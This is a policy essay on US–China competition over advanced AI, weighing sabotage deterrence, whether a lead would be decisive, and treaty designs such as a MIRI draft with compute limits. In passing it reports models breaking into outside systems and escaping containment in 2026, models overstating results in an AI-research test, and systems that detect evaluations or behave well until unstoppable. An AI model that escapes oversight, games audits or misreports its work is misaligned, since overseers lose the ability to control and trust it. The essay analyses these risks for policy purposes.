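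The threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that the main thing to watch for is fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems design the next generation without people. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give a rival time to notice and act. They want governments to discuss which activities they would not tolerate, check where chips are, and use AI to help inspect data centres. They also want countries to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as an escalation.

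In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and doubt that MAIM has them. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison misleading, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM stops a project before it succeeds. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The table combines two of the seven features, both of which concern retaliation.

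| Nuclear deterrence has | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Progress is gradual, so no single step justifies an attack | Automated AI research is a usable line, and vague lines can deter too |
| Attacks that are easy to see coming | Countries could hide projects or misjudge their abilities | Most laboratories have weak security, so states can spy on them |
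| A known attacker | AI could disguise who was responsible | The risk of sabotage deters whoever is behind it |
| Reliable retaliation | Sabotage might fail, and developers could rebuild elsewhere | Large data centres and chip supplies are easy to disrupt for now |
| Weapons that stay under control | AI might escape its makers | This gives even allies a reason to intervene |
| Rules that both sides understand | Few officials know or accept MAIM | Attitudes will change as officials see what is at stake |

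Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage does not have to resemble nuclear retaliation to deter. Their answers about visibility and vulnerability are weaker because they depend on present conditions. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if projects became resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond.

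Researchers at RAND have objected that the threat of sabotage is too weak to deter a government, and also too dangerous. They argue that a government that stops its project loses roughly as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well keep going. Mazarr, who co-wrote that critique, also doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. His greatest fear is a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's progress and may start a war over a misreading. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this fear would exist in any race to superintelligence, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it.

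Delaney later estimated MAIM's chance of working in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down after such a delay rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25% chance of working. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Delaney's figures are guesses, but they show that MAIM could easily start a war, even though it is meant to prevent one.

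RAND's alternative is to make AI industries harder to destroy. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's projects, and to protect and disperse their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on the projects staying vulnerable. Which advice is better depends mostly on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. If progress is gradual, a country can survive being somewhat behind and has little reason to attack, but if it is sudden, a protected project could look like an attempt at domination that nobody can stop.

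MAIM does not really remove the need for an agreement. Its least ambitious form needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja say the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. In practice, governments would have to solve many of the inspection problems that a treaty raises while threatening to bomb each other's data centres.

### Could a smaller disaster produce an agreement?

Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, thinks that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get the two countries to negotiate. He points out that countries with very different outlooks have worked together on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. The ozone layer is a poor comparison, because no country expected to gain global dominance by making the chemicals that damaged it. The Cuban missile crisis is closer to AI, because the superpowers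 were frightened by a technology that they had built themselves and that each considered vital.

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two countries came close to war. One of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August, with Britain, they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

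The crisis helped to produce that treaty, but the three countries had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so they already had a proposal to return to. The talks had stalled over underground tests, which were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow would allow no more than three. In the end the countries left out underground tests and banned only those that each side could detect from outside the other's borders. Even after coming close to nuclear war, they did not accept intrusive inspections. The treaty did not limit their arsenals either, and the Soviet stockpile grew more than tenfold by the mid-1980s.

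An AI accident might similarly lead to an agreement limited to what governments could already check. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* observes that policymakers could often foresee the forces behind earlier shocks, but mostly failed to plan for them and had to scramble afterwards. If that happens with AI, governments will be frightened and have no agreement ready to sign.

The COVID-19 pandemic was far deadlier than the missile crisis and did much less for cooperation. It killed more than seven million people by official counts, and both the United States and China suffered badly. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that American soldiers had brought the virus to Wuhan, while Trump called it the "Chinese virus". Trump also began to withdraw the United States from the World Health Organization. When the organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement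 in May 2025, the United States had left the negotiations.

An AI disaster would probably begin in one country, perhaps inside a single company. In this respect it would be more like the Covid-19 pandemic than the Cuban missile crisis. The pandemic began in one country, its origin was disputed, and the US and Chinese governments each found it useful to blame the other. The missile crisis was a near miss that the American and Soviet leaders had to end together, and each could see how his own decisions had contributed to it.

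### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that unreleased models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both developers paused training on their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. The incidents were small compared with the disasters people fear, but they were failures of control at two of the world's leading developers.

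Congress reacted quickly. By 23 July, members of the House had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called OpenAI's leadership decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Members of both parties demanded answers from the company (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026).

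The administration's position changed less. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported on 23 July that the White House was monitoring the incident. The release of Mythos in April had already pushed the administration towards testing models. In September Bessent still ruled out a pause, and Trump still played down the danger. Before the talks with China, American officials reportedly suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information about AI-directed cyberattacks. That proposal addressed the kind of harm the incidents had caused, but not the speed of AI development.

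Beijing's reaction is harder to judge. Xi Jinping called for measures against AI risks on 16 July, a week before the White House was reported to be monitoring the breach, so his speech is weak evidence that the incidents had changed his mind. In late August, a post from the state broadcaster CCTV set out what many observers took to be China's conditions for the talks. The post called for separating genuine security threats from technological competition, and said the United States should investigate its own companies before asking China to restrict models. The Center for American Progress saw an opening in this position, but it also allowed China to treat loss of control as an American problem.

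The two governments did agree in September on a channel for discussing AI risks (see "What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far"). The incidents probably made those talks more serious, but they cannot have prompted them, because the governments had already decided in May to hold a dialogue. The incidents seem to have affected the companies more. ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI slowed AI development in September, though by then their leaders were worried about much more than the two breaches.

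### Why a disaster might not help

Small accidents may give little warning of a large one. A weak system that misbehaves is easy to catch, but a very capable one would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. The failures people see may therefore come mostly from systems that are not yet very dangerous. Developers will fix those failures, and governments may conclude that the problem is under control. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the way decades without a nuclear war have led people to behave as if deterrence will always work. If the first failure of a very capable system is catastrophic, developers will have no chance to fix it.

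The accidents may also become routine. In a July 2026 analysis, RAND considers futures in which AI incidents spread through infrastructure, supply chains and labour markets. Countries that recover well could overtake those that built advanced AI first. A government that expects to cope better than its rival has less reason to want an agreement, because recovering from accidents becomes another way to compete.

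Assigning blame is another obstacle. If an AI system shut down a power grid, investigators might take months to work out whether it had escaped, obeyed a hostile government or been stolen by criminals, but leaders would have to respond sooner. With MAIM in force, the country that suffered the damage might mistake an accident for the sabotage it had been expecting and retaliate. A channel for explaining accidents quickly would help if each government believed the other's explanation.

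A disaster can also make the technology more attractive. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed the world what nuclear weapons could do to a city, and within two weeks Stalin had set up a special committee to speed up the Soviet bomb project. AI accidents may similarly attract governments by showing what the systems can do. In the July incidents, developers could not fully control their models, but the models also showed a skill at breaking into computers that any intelligence agency would want. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that witnesses at the 30 September hearing went through the Hugging Face breach in detail, yet senators still split over whether slowing down would hand China the lead.

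## Second outcome without a treaty: one side leads and sets the terms

The fear of handing China the lead can be an argument for a treaty, though people usually raise it as an argument against one. The United States is ahead now, so it may get better terms than it would if it waited and China overtook it.

Five things have to happen for this fear to come true:

1. China overtakes the United States in frontier AI.
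2. Its lead is large and lasting.
3. The lead gives China military or economic power over the United States.
4. Beijing uses that power to impose terms.
5. Those terms are worse than the ones Washington could have had earlier.

If each of these five steps had a 70% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 17%. That would still be a serious risk, but a much smaller one than it looks from any single step.

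### Could China overtake?

China's clearest advantage is electricity. In 2024 it generated more than twice as much as the United States, and it added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity while the United States added about 50. Plentiful power can partly make up for inferior chips. In 2025, for example, Huawei launched a system that links 384 of its own AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the system had about two-thirds more computing power than Nvidia's best system of the time, but used nearly four times as much electricity.

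Making enough of the chips is harder. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, but it had not yet produced a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for one by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

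Stealing American models would be quicker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, of which only the highest would protect a company against a well-resourced state that made the theft a top priority. They put AI companies at about level two or three and doubt that any quick fix would get them to four or five. But copying the best American model would only let China catch up. To get ahead, China would have to improve the model, which takes compute. It would also need chips to run it, and a country with a fifth of its rival's chips can run only about a fifth as many copies.

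Open-weight models help China in a different way. If much of the world builds its software on free Chinese models, Beijing may gain influence over markets and technical standards without having the best AI. But China can't keep a decisive lead while its companies give away their best models. They would have to stop publishing those models first, and outsiders would notice.

China is therefore unlikely to overtake the United States in the next year or two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also predicted that the United States will stay ahead in the near future, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*. China's chances look better in the 2030s, if its chipmakers catch up. Its chances would also improve if the United States paused AI development on its own for longer than its lead of about eight months.

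### How months could become a decisive lead

Automated AI research could let one great power dominate another with a lead of only eight months, which would not normally be enough. Suppose the leading country builds AI that makes its research ten times faster, and its rival builds the same AI eight months later. In those eight months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 80 months, or more than six years, at the old pace. If the leader's newer systems speed up research even more, the gap keeps growing.

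The AI Futures Project thinks something like this may be about to start. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) compares that scenario with an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, the forecasters calculated that AI had made progress about 1.7 times faster, which is five months ahead of the scenario.

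At today's estimated speed-up of 1.7, an eight-month lead is worth only about 14 months of ordinary progress. The danger comes from the advances the forecasters expect next. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expect AI to reach the point in 2027 where a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before this update, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

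A test that Epoch AI published in October 2026 suggests otherwise. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how leading models tried to invent a training technique as good as a recent one by human researchers that the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

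*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, gives a reason to distrust tests on which AI agents do better, which mostly use narrow tasks with easily checked answers. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

Both the forecast and the test could be right, because AI can speed up research without having good ideas of its own. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster with the help of an AI model. Those who had Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with an older model, Opus 4.6. That was a well-defined task, and in research as a whole, the parts that AI can't speed up soon become the limit. Even if AI does everything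 else instantly, research can go at most five times faster if people still have to do a fifth of the work at their old pace, or 20 times faster if they have to do a twentieth. Epoch AI's result suggests that the human share is still substantial, while the AI Futures Project expects it to disappear within about a year.

Neither result settles the matter. Epoch AI tested only one technique, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on their quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November they thought the acceleration from AI was ahead of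 schedule. The two assessments measured different things, but the forecasters' views changed so much in nine months that they could easily change again.

If research does accelerate soon, the United States will probably benefit more than China, because automated researchers need chips to run on and to test their ideas, and the United States has more of them. This weakens the case for fearing a decisive Chinese lead. China needs years to overtake the United States, so an acceleration in 2027 would begin while the United States was still ahead. If progress stays gradual, China has time to overtake, but a lead of a few months is then much less likely to be decisive.

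China could still lead during an intelligence explosion if the acceleration began in the 2030s, after it had solved its chip shortage. It might also lead in hardware while trailing in software. Factories may matter more than algorithms once AI can design weapons and robots faster than people can build them. In 2024 China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots, nearly nine times as many as the United States.

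How far ahead a country is matters, as well as which country is ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI passing through numbered levels of ability. A country at level 30 might dominate a country at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could dominate one at level 29. They also point out that a country would have no decisive strategic advantage to use if it lost control of its AI during an intelligence explosion.

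### Power over a country with nuclear weapons

Even if China got far ahead, the United States would still have nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether AGI will break the deterrence that kept the Cold War superpowers from total war. James Fearon doubts that it will and points to North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons still make it very hard to invade, and American superiority has not stopped it from developing them.

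To escape this kind of deterrence, China would need either a first strike that destroyed almost all of America's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to hit submarines, bombers, missiles and hidden stores at almost the same time, in an operation nobody could rehearse. If ten American missile submarines were at sea and AI gave China a 95% chance of destroying each one, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one survived. A single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

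This calculation assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. But if AI made the oceans transparent, China might find every submarine at once. Fearon replies that countries would adapt. They could build decoys or move missile submarines into a lake (a colleague of his suggested Lake Superior). A perfect defence would be harder still, because missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that couldn't get missiles through could smuggle bombs in, as criminals do with drugs.

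These countermeasures take time, and a country whose AI did ten years of military research in one might act before its rival had finished them. Fearon replies that the attacker also needs time to manufacture what its AI designs and to train its forces to use it. He is probably right that this rules out a sudden conquest of the United States in the near future. His argument is less reassuring over a longer period, because China is so good at manufacturing.

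He also accepts that AGI could help a country win territory that its opponent does not consider vital. Better targeting might let China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can therefore beat a stronger opponent. Washington would accept a much greater risk to protect American cities than to protect Taiwan, so a Chinese lead threatens Taiwan far more than it threatens American independence.

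### What Beijing could demand

China has already won concessions without leading in AI. It processes about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars, weapons and electronics. In April 2025, during a trade war that Trump's tariffs had escalated, Beijing began to require licences to export seven of them, and some Western car factories soon ran short. That summer the United States lifted new restrictions on sales of chip-design software to China as part of a deal to restore the supply. An economy transformed by AI could give Beijing more ways to apply this sort of pressure. But both sides gave something up in the rare-earth deal, which is far from one side dictating terms.

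Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger militarily than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted. Americans who hope to use AI to spread their country's values want to do so without causing more harm than they find morally acceptable. Beijing might accept more harm, though presumably not the loss of its own cities.

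The terms of an agreement can still depend heavily on who is ahead when governments write it. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967. China qualified because it had tested one in 1964. India had not, so joining would have required it never to build one. India never signed, and it tested a bomb in 1974. An AI treaty written while China led might similarly let China keep its most advanced systems and forbid others to build their own, but the United States would be in a much better position to refuse than India was.

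### The case for an American lead

If terms depend on who is ahead, the United States might do better to wait to negotiate until its lead is larger. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in 2024. He argued that a healthy lead would buy time for alignment work and let the United States negotiate from strength. The United States could then oversee an international safety regime, he argued, and share AI's peaceful benefits with China if China cooperated.

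Some people who want a treaty accept part of this. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that cooperation might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead. The US government could then control frontier AI through its own laws. Given the weak security at AI companies that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, the security condition is not close to being met.

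Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to use the same lead for both alignment work and bargaining. If it were eight months ahead and spent six of them on alignment, it would have only two months left to bargain with. An intelligence explosion would make each month of lead more valuable, but the United States would also give up more with each month of delay.

The plan to negotiate from strength has another gap. Rendall and colleagues say that Washington would have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety regime, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, Washington could do neither. An American lead would then give the US some time to work on safety but would do little to make China comply.

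Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing with a series of payoff tables. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not get a decisive strategic advantage. Racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

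That is strictly true, but the change is smaller than it sounds. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. The tables need another change to favour restraint, such as an even lower value for racing alone. Their argument that racing provokes a rival is stronger. If the United States expects its own restraint to make China's much more likely, it has a good reason to hold back, even with these numbers.

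Aschenbrenner's offer also depends on China believing it. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's older theory of war to this problem. War destroys a great deal, so two rational governments should usually prefer a deal that reflects their relative strength. One reason they may fail to reach a deal is that they can't commit to keeping it. If the United States were about to build a superintelligence, it could promise to share the benefits and respect China's independence, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had built one. China might therefore prefer to act while it still could.

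### Terms from behind

Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which the country that is behind gets most of what it wants. An American company, working with the US government, builds AI that can do almost all the work people do remotely. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and nobody manages to steal the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to start an intelligence explosion, so it threatens war unless they stop. To avoid a war that might become nuclear, the two governments agree to let China check that American AI development is moving slowly. Most of the inspections take place in the United States, because most of the chips are there. China may also get the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

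They offer this as a plausible future, not as their main prediction. Its weak point is the credibility of the threat. Mazarr doubts that either government would have good enough intelligence about the other's AI to justify starting a war, and Washington might well think Beijing was bluffing. But in Fearon's auction, the side that cares more has the advantage. If China's leaders believed an American superintelligence would end their rule, they might accept a greater risk of war than the United States would accept to build it a few years sooner. Fearon thinks such a belief would be mistaken, but a mistaken belief could make the threat just as credible.

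The story weakens the case for a leader to wait for better terms. As the American lead grows, China has less to lose by making threats, so the United States may be in its strongest bargaining position before China becomes desperate.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States has tried to negotiate from a monopoly before. In June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, including uranium mining, and would send inspectors to every country. Violators would face swift punishment, which no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working.

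The Soviet Union instead proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and work out the controls later. It also refused to give up its veto. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

The American monopoly lasted until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that closely copied an American design obtained by its spies. The Central Intelligence Agency had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Even while it lasted, the monopoly gave Washington little control over Soviet behaviour. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin, and the Western powers had to supply the city by air for almost a year.

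The monopoly did not give Washington more leverage because the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe, and President Truman was not prepared to threaten a new war over the plan. Moscow also expected to have its own bomb eventually, so it had little reason to accept terms under which only the Americans would know how to build one.

Officials often compare superintelligence to the early atomic bomb, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* examines how useful the comparison is. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence could design a better version of itself and catch spies trying to copy it. A country with the only superintelligence might therefore be in a much stronger position than the United States was in 1946. But as long as China keeps its nuclear weapons and some ability to steal or copy American research,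 it can refuse American terms and catch up, as Stalin did.

A more generous American offer might not have worked. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and he may never have intended to accept inspectors. So the Baruch Plan's failure is evidence that a country with a monopoly can't dictate terms, but it is weaker evidence that an early compromise would have succeeded.

Later arms talks are also relevant to the fear of negotiating from behind. By 1972, when the two superpowers first agreed to limit their long-range missiles, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The agreement let it keep more missile launchers than the United States, though the Americans had more warheads. These terms were much worse for Washington than Baruch's, but they were far from submission.

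### When a leader gains by signing early

Suppose that the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 in total, and that a treaty signed now would give the United States 60 and China 40. If they don't sign, one of them will eventually pull ahead. If its lead is decisive, the leader will get 90 and the other country 10. If nuclear weapons and copying limit what the leader can do, the split will be 65 to 35. In a disaster, both countries get nothing. These numbers are invented to show which beliefs affect the decision to sign. The table shows what waiting is worth to the United States, compared with 60 for signing now.

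| What Washington believes | Value of waiting if there is no risk of disaster | Value of waiting if there is a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| A lead is decisive, and the US has an 80% chance of having it | 74 | 67 |
| A lead is decisive, and the US has a 60% chance of having it | 58 | 52 |
| A lead is limited, and the US has an 80% chance of having it | 59 | 53 |
| A lead is limited, and the US has a 60% chance of having it | 53 | 48 |

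Waiting is better only if Washington thinks a lead is decisive and is confident it will have one. With a 10% risk of disaster, it would have to be at least 71% sure of staying ahead. Doubts like Fearon's therefore make a Chinese lead less frightening, but they also give the United States less to gain by waiting for a bigger lead of its own.

China has to agree too. Without any risk of disaster, the total is 100 whether the countries sign early or wait, so anything one gains by signing early comes from the other. With a 10% risk, waiting is worth only 90 to the two countries together, while a treaty that removed the risk would be worth 100. If they agree about the odds, they can always divide the 100 so that both are better off. A confident American government could ask for 70 instead of 60, and China would still do better by accepting.

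The danger is that both countries expect to win. Suppose a lead is decisive, and Washington thinks it has an 80% chance of being ahead while Beijing thinks its own chance is 60%. With the same 10% risk of disaster, Washington will want at least 67 and Beijing at least 52. Together they want 119 when only 100 is available, so no treaty can satisfy them both. If they believed a lead would bring only a limited advantage, they would want about 101 between them, and a slightly greater fear of disaster would make a deal possible.

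All of this assumes that both countries would keep the treaty. If China could secretly break it, signing might be worth much less than 60 to the United States (see "How compliance could be checked"). But a promise of restraint is easier to believe before either side has a decisive advantage. If the treaty also stops either country from gaining one, neither has to rely on the goodwill of a rival that has become too strong to punish.

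## What a treaty would limit

A treaty can't simply forbid a decisive strategic advantage, so it has to limit something that leads to one and that officials can measure, such as the size of a training run or the number of chips in a building. The proposals differ on what to limit, when the limits should start and what should end them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed proposal in November 2025.

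### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows when during development that ability would appear, so the draft restricts the steps towards it.

The treaty would mainly limit training compute. Countries would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

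A common rule of thumb helps show which models this would cover. Training a language model takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), for each token, or piece of a word, in its training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table gives rough figures for other models, including Meta's Llama series and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

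| Model | Training compute compared with the limit | If a developer trained it under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Under 1% | No approval needed |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 31% | Approval and monitoring |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 84% | Approval and monitoring |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 times | Banned |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 times | Banned |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 times | Banned |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 38 times | Banned |

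MIRI counts between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Public estimates put the largest models of that year above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a hundred times the limit. People could keep using all of these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. This restriction is tight because developers now get much of a model's reasoning ability from further training. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, probably with more than 10²³ FLOP.

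A fixed numerical limit is arbitrary, but it leaves two hostile governments less to argue about than the question of whether a project is dangerous. MIRI cites the precedent of a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions.

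The draft would also require each country, within 120 days, to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. China's register would have to include the H200s in storage in Hong Kong. The 16-chip threshold comes from the training limits. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not easily complete a banned run.

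On the same assumptions, however, a country that renounced the treaty while it had a large cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. If countries destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, MIRI thinks such a breakout might take a decade or more. But that would also make cheating more rewarding, because a hidden stock of 100,000 chips, which gives little advantage while other countries have millions, would give a large one if they had none.

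### Why the draft restricts research

A limit on compute alone would weaken over time, because better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, after about four years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 10²⁶ FLOP using today's methods. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, it would take two years. A single invention can also improve efficiency suddenly. By one estimate that MIRI uses, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of seven.

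MIRI proposes banning research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. Work on specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, could continue. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, so the ban would affect few researchers directly.

Governments have restricted research before, with mixed results. American law treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A better training method would be even harder to keep secret, because anyone with a few chips could test it.

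AI can now do some of this research, and the draft is not well suited to that. MIRI wanted countries to stop before AI could automate much of AI development. It warned that after that point, countries would need more invasive measures, because they would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. A treaty signed now would therefore need some rule against using existing models to develop better ones.

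### Who decides, and when it ends

The United States and China would start as the only members of an executive council, which would act by consensus. Each country could veto the decisions of the technical body that would run the system. The head of that body could change a compute limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

If a developer exceeded the limits without permission, the other parties would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could end with action to disrupt the project. That threat resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal to deter such projects by threatening sabotage, but under a treaty both sides would already have agreed on the limits and on a procedure for settling disputes.

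Unlike the Baruch Plan, the draft keeps the veto, which makes it easier for Beijing and Washington to accept but harder to enforce against either of them. The council could hardly order action against one of its two members, so each would rely mainly on its own measures against the other.

The draft treaty has no expiry date. Governments might lift the limits once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence, and there were strong controls on misuse. Since the council acts by consensus, either country could refuse to relax the limits, and the other would then have to accept them indefinitely or leave the treaty.

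Governments would reach this agreement in stages, starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures and adding more demanding commitments as political support grew. Chips could also be collected in stages, from the largest data centres in the first ten days and from those with more than 10,000 H100s in the next 30, though a slower schedule would give governments more time to hide the remaining chips. Nuclear arms control also advanced in stages, but it took 28 years to get from the 1963 hotline to the large cuts of the 1991 START treaty. Forecasters who expect superhuman AI before 2030 would say there isn't time for such a slow process.

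### Limits that wait for a warning

A government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept MIRI's limits today, but it might accept limits that apply only if the danger appears. In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty of this kind. Developers could continue to build larger models, but those who used more than a certain amount of compute would face audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt a project if it found the risk unacceptable.

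In the game theory, one unworried government is enough to start a race. A conditional treaty helps with this problem because governments can sign it without first agreeing on whether its condition will be met. An unworried government can sign because it expects the condition never to be met, while a worried one signs because it expects that it will be.

Some frontier systems can distinguish tests from ordinary use, so an audit may miss a danger. If an audit does find one, the dangerous model already exists, and governments must control its use and protect it from theft. The leading country would also be closer to AGI than ever and have a strong incentive to dispute the evidence. In RAND's repeated game, restraint was easiest while AGI still seemed far off. A conditional treaty would require restraint when AGI is near, which is a good plan only if the leaders have become much more frightened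 by then.

In January 2026, Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published a plan by the philosopher William MacAskill for the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts would decide when one was beginning, guided by agreed tests and economic measures. The United States would have promised in advance to then pause frontier AI development for one month and hold an international convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal AI models in the meantime. The delegates would draft treaties on AI and on issues it might soon make urgent, including new weapons, the ownership of resources in space and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

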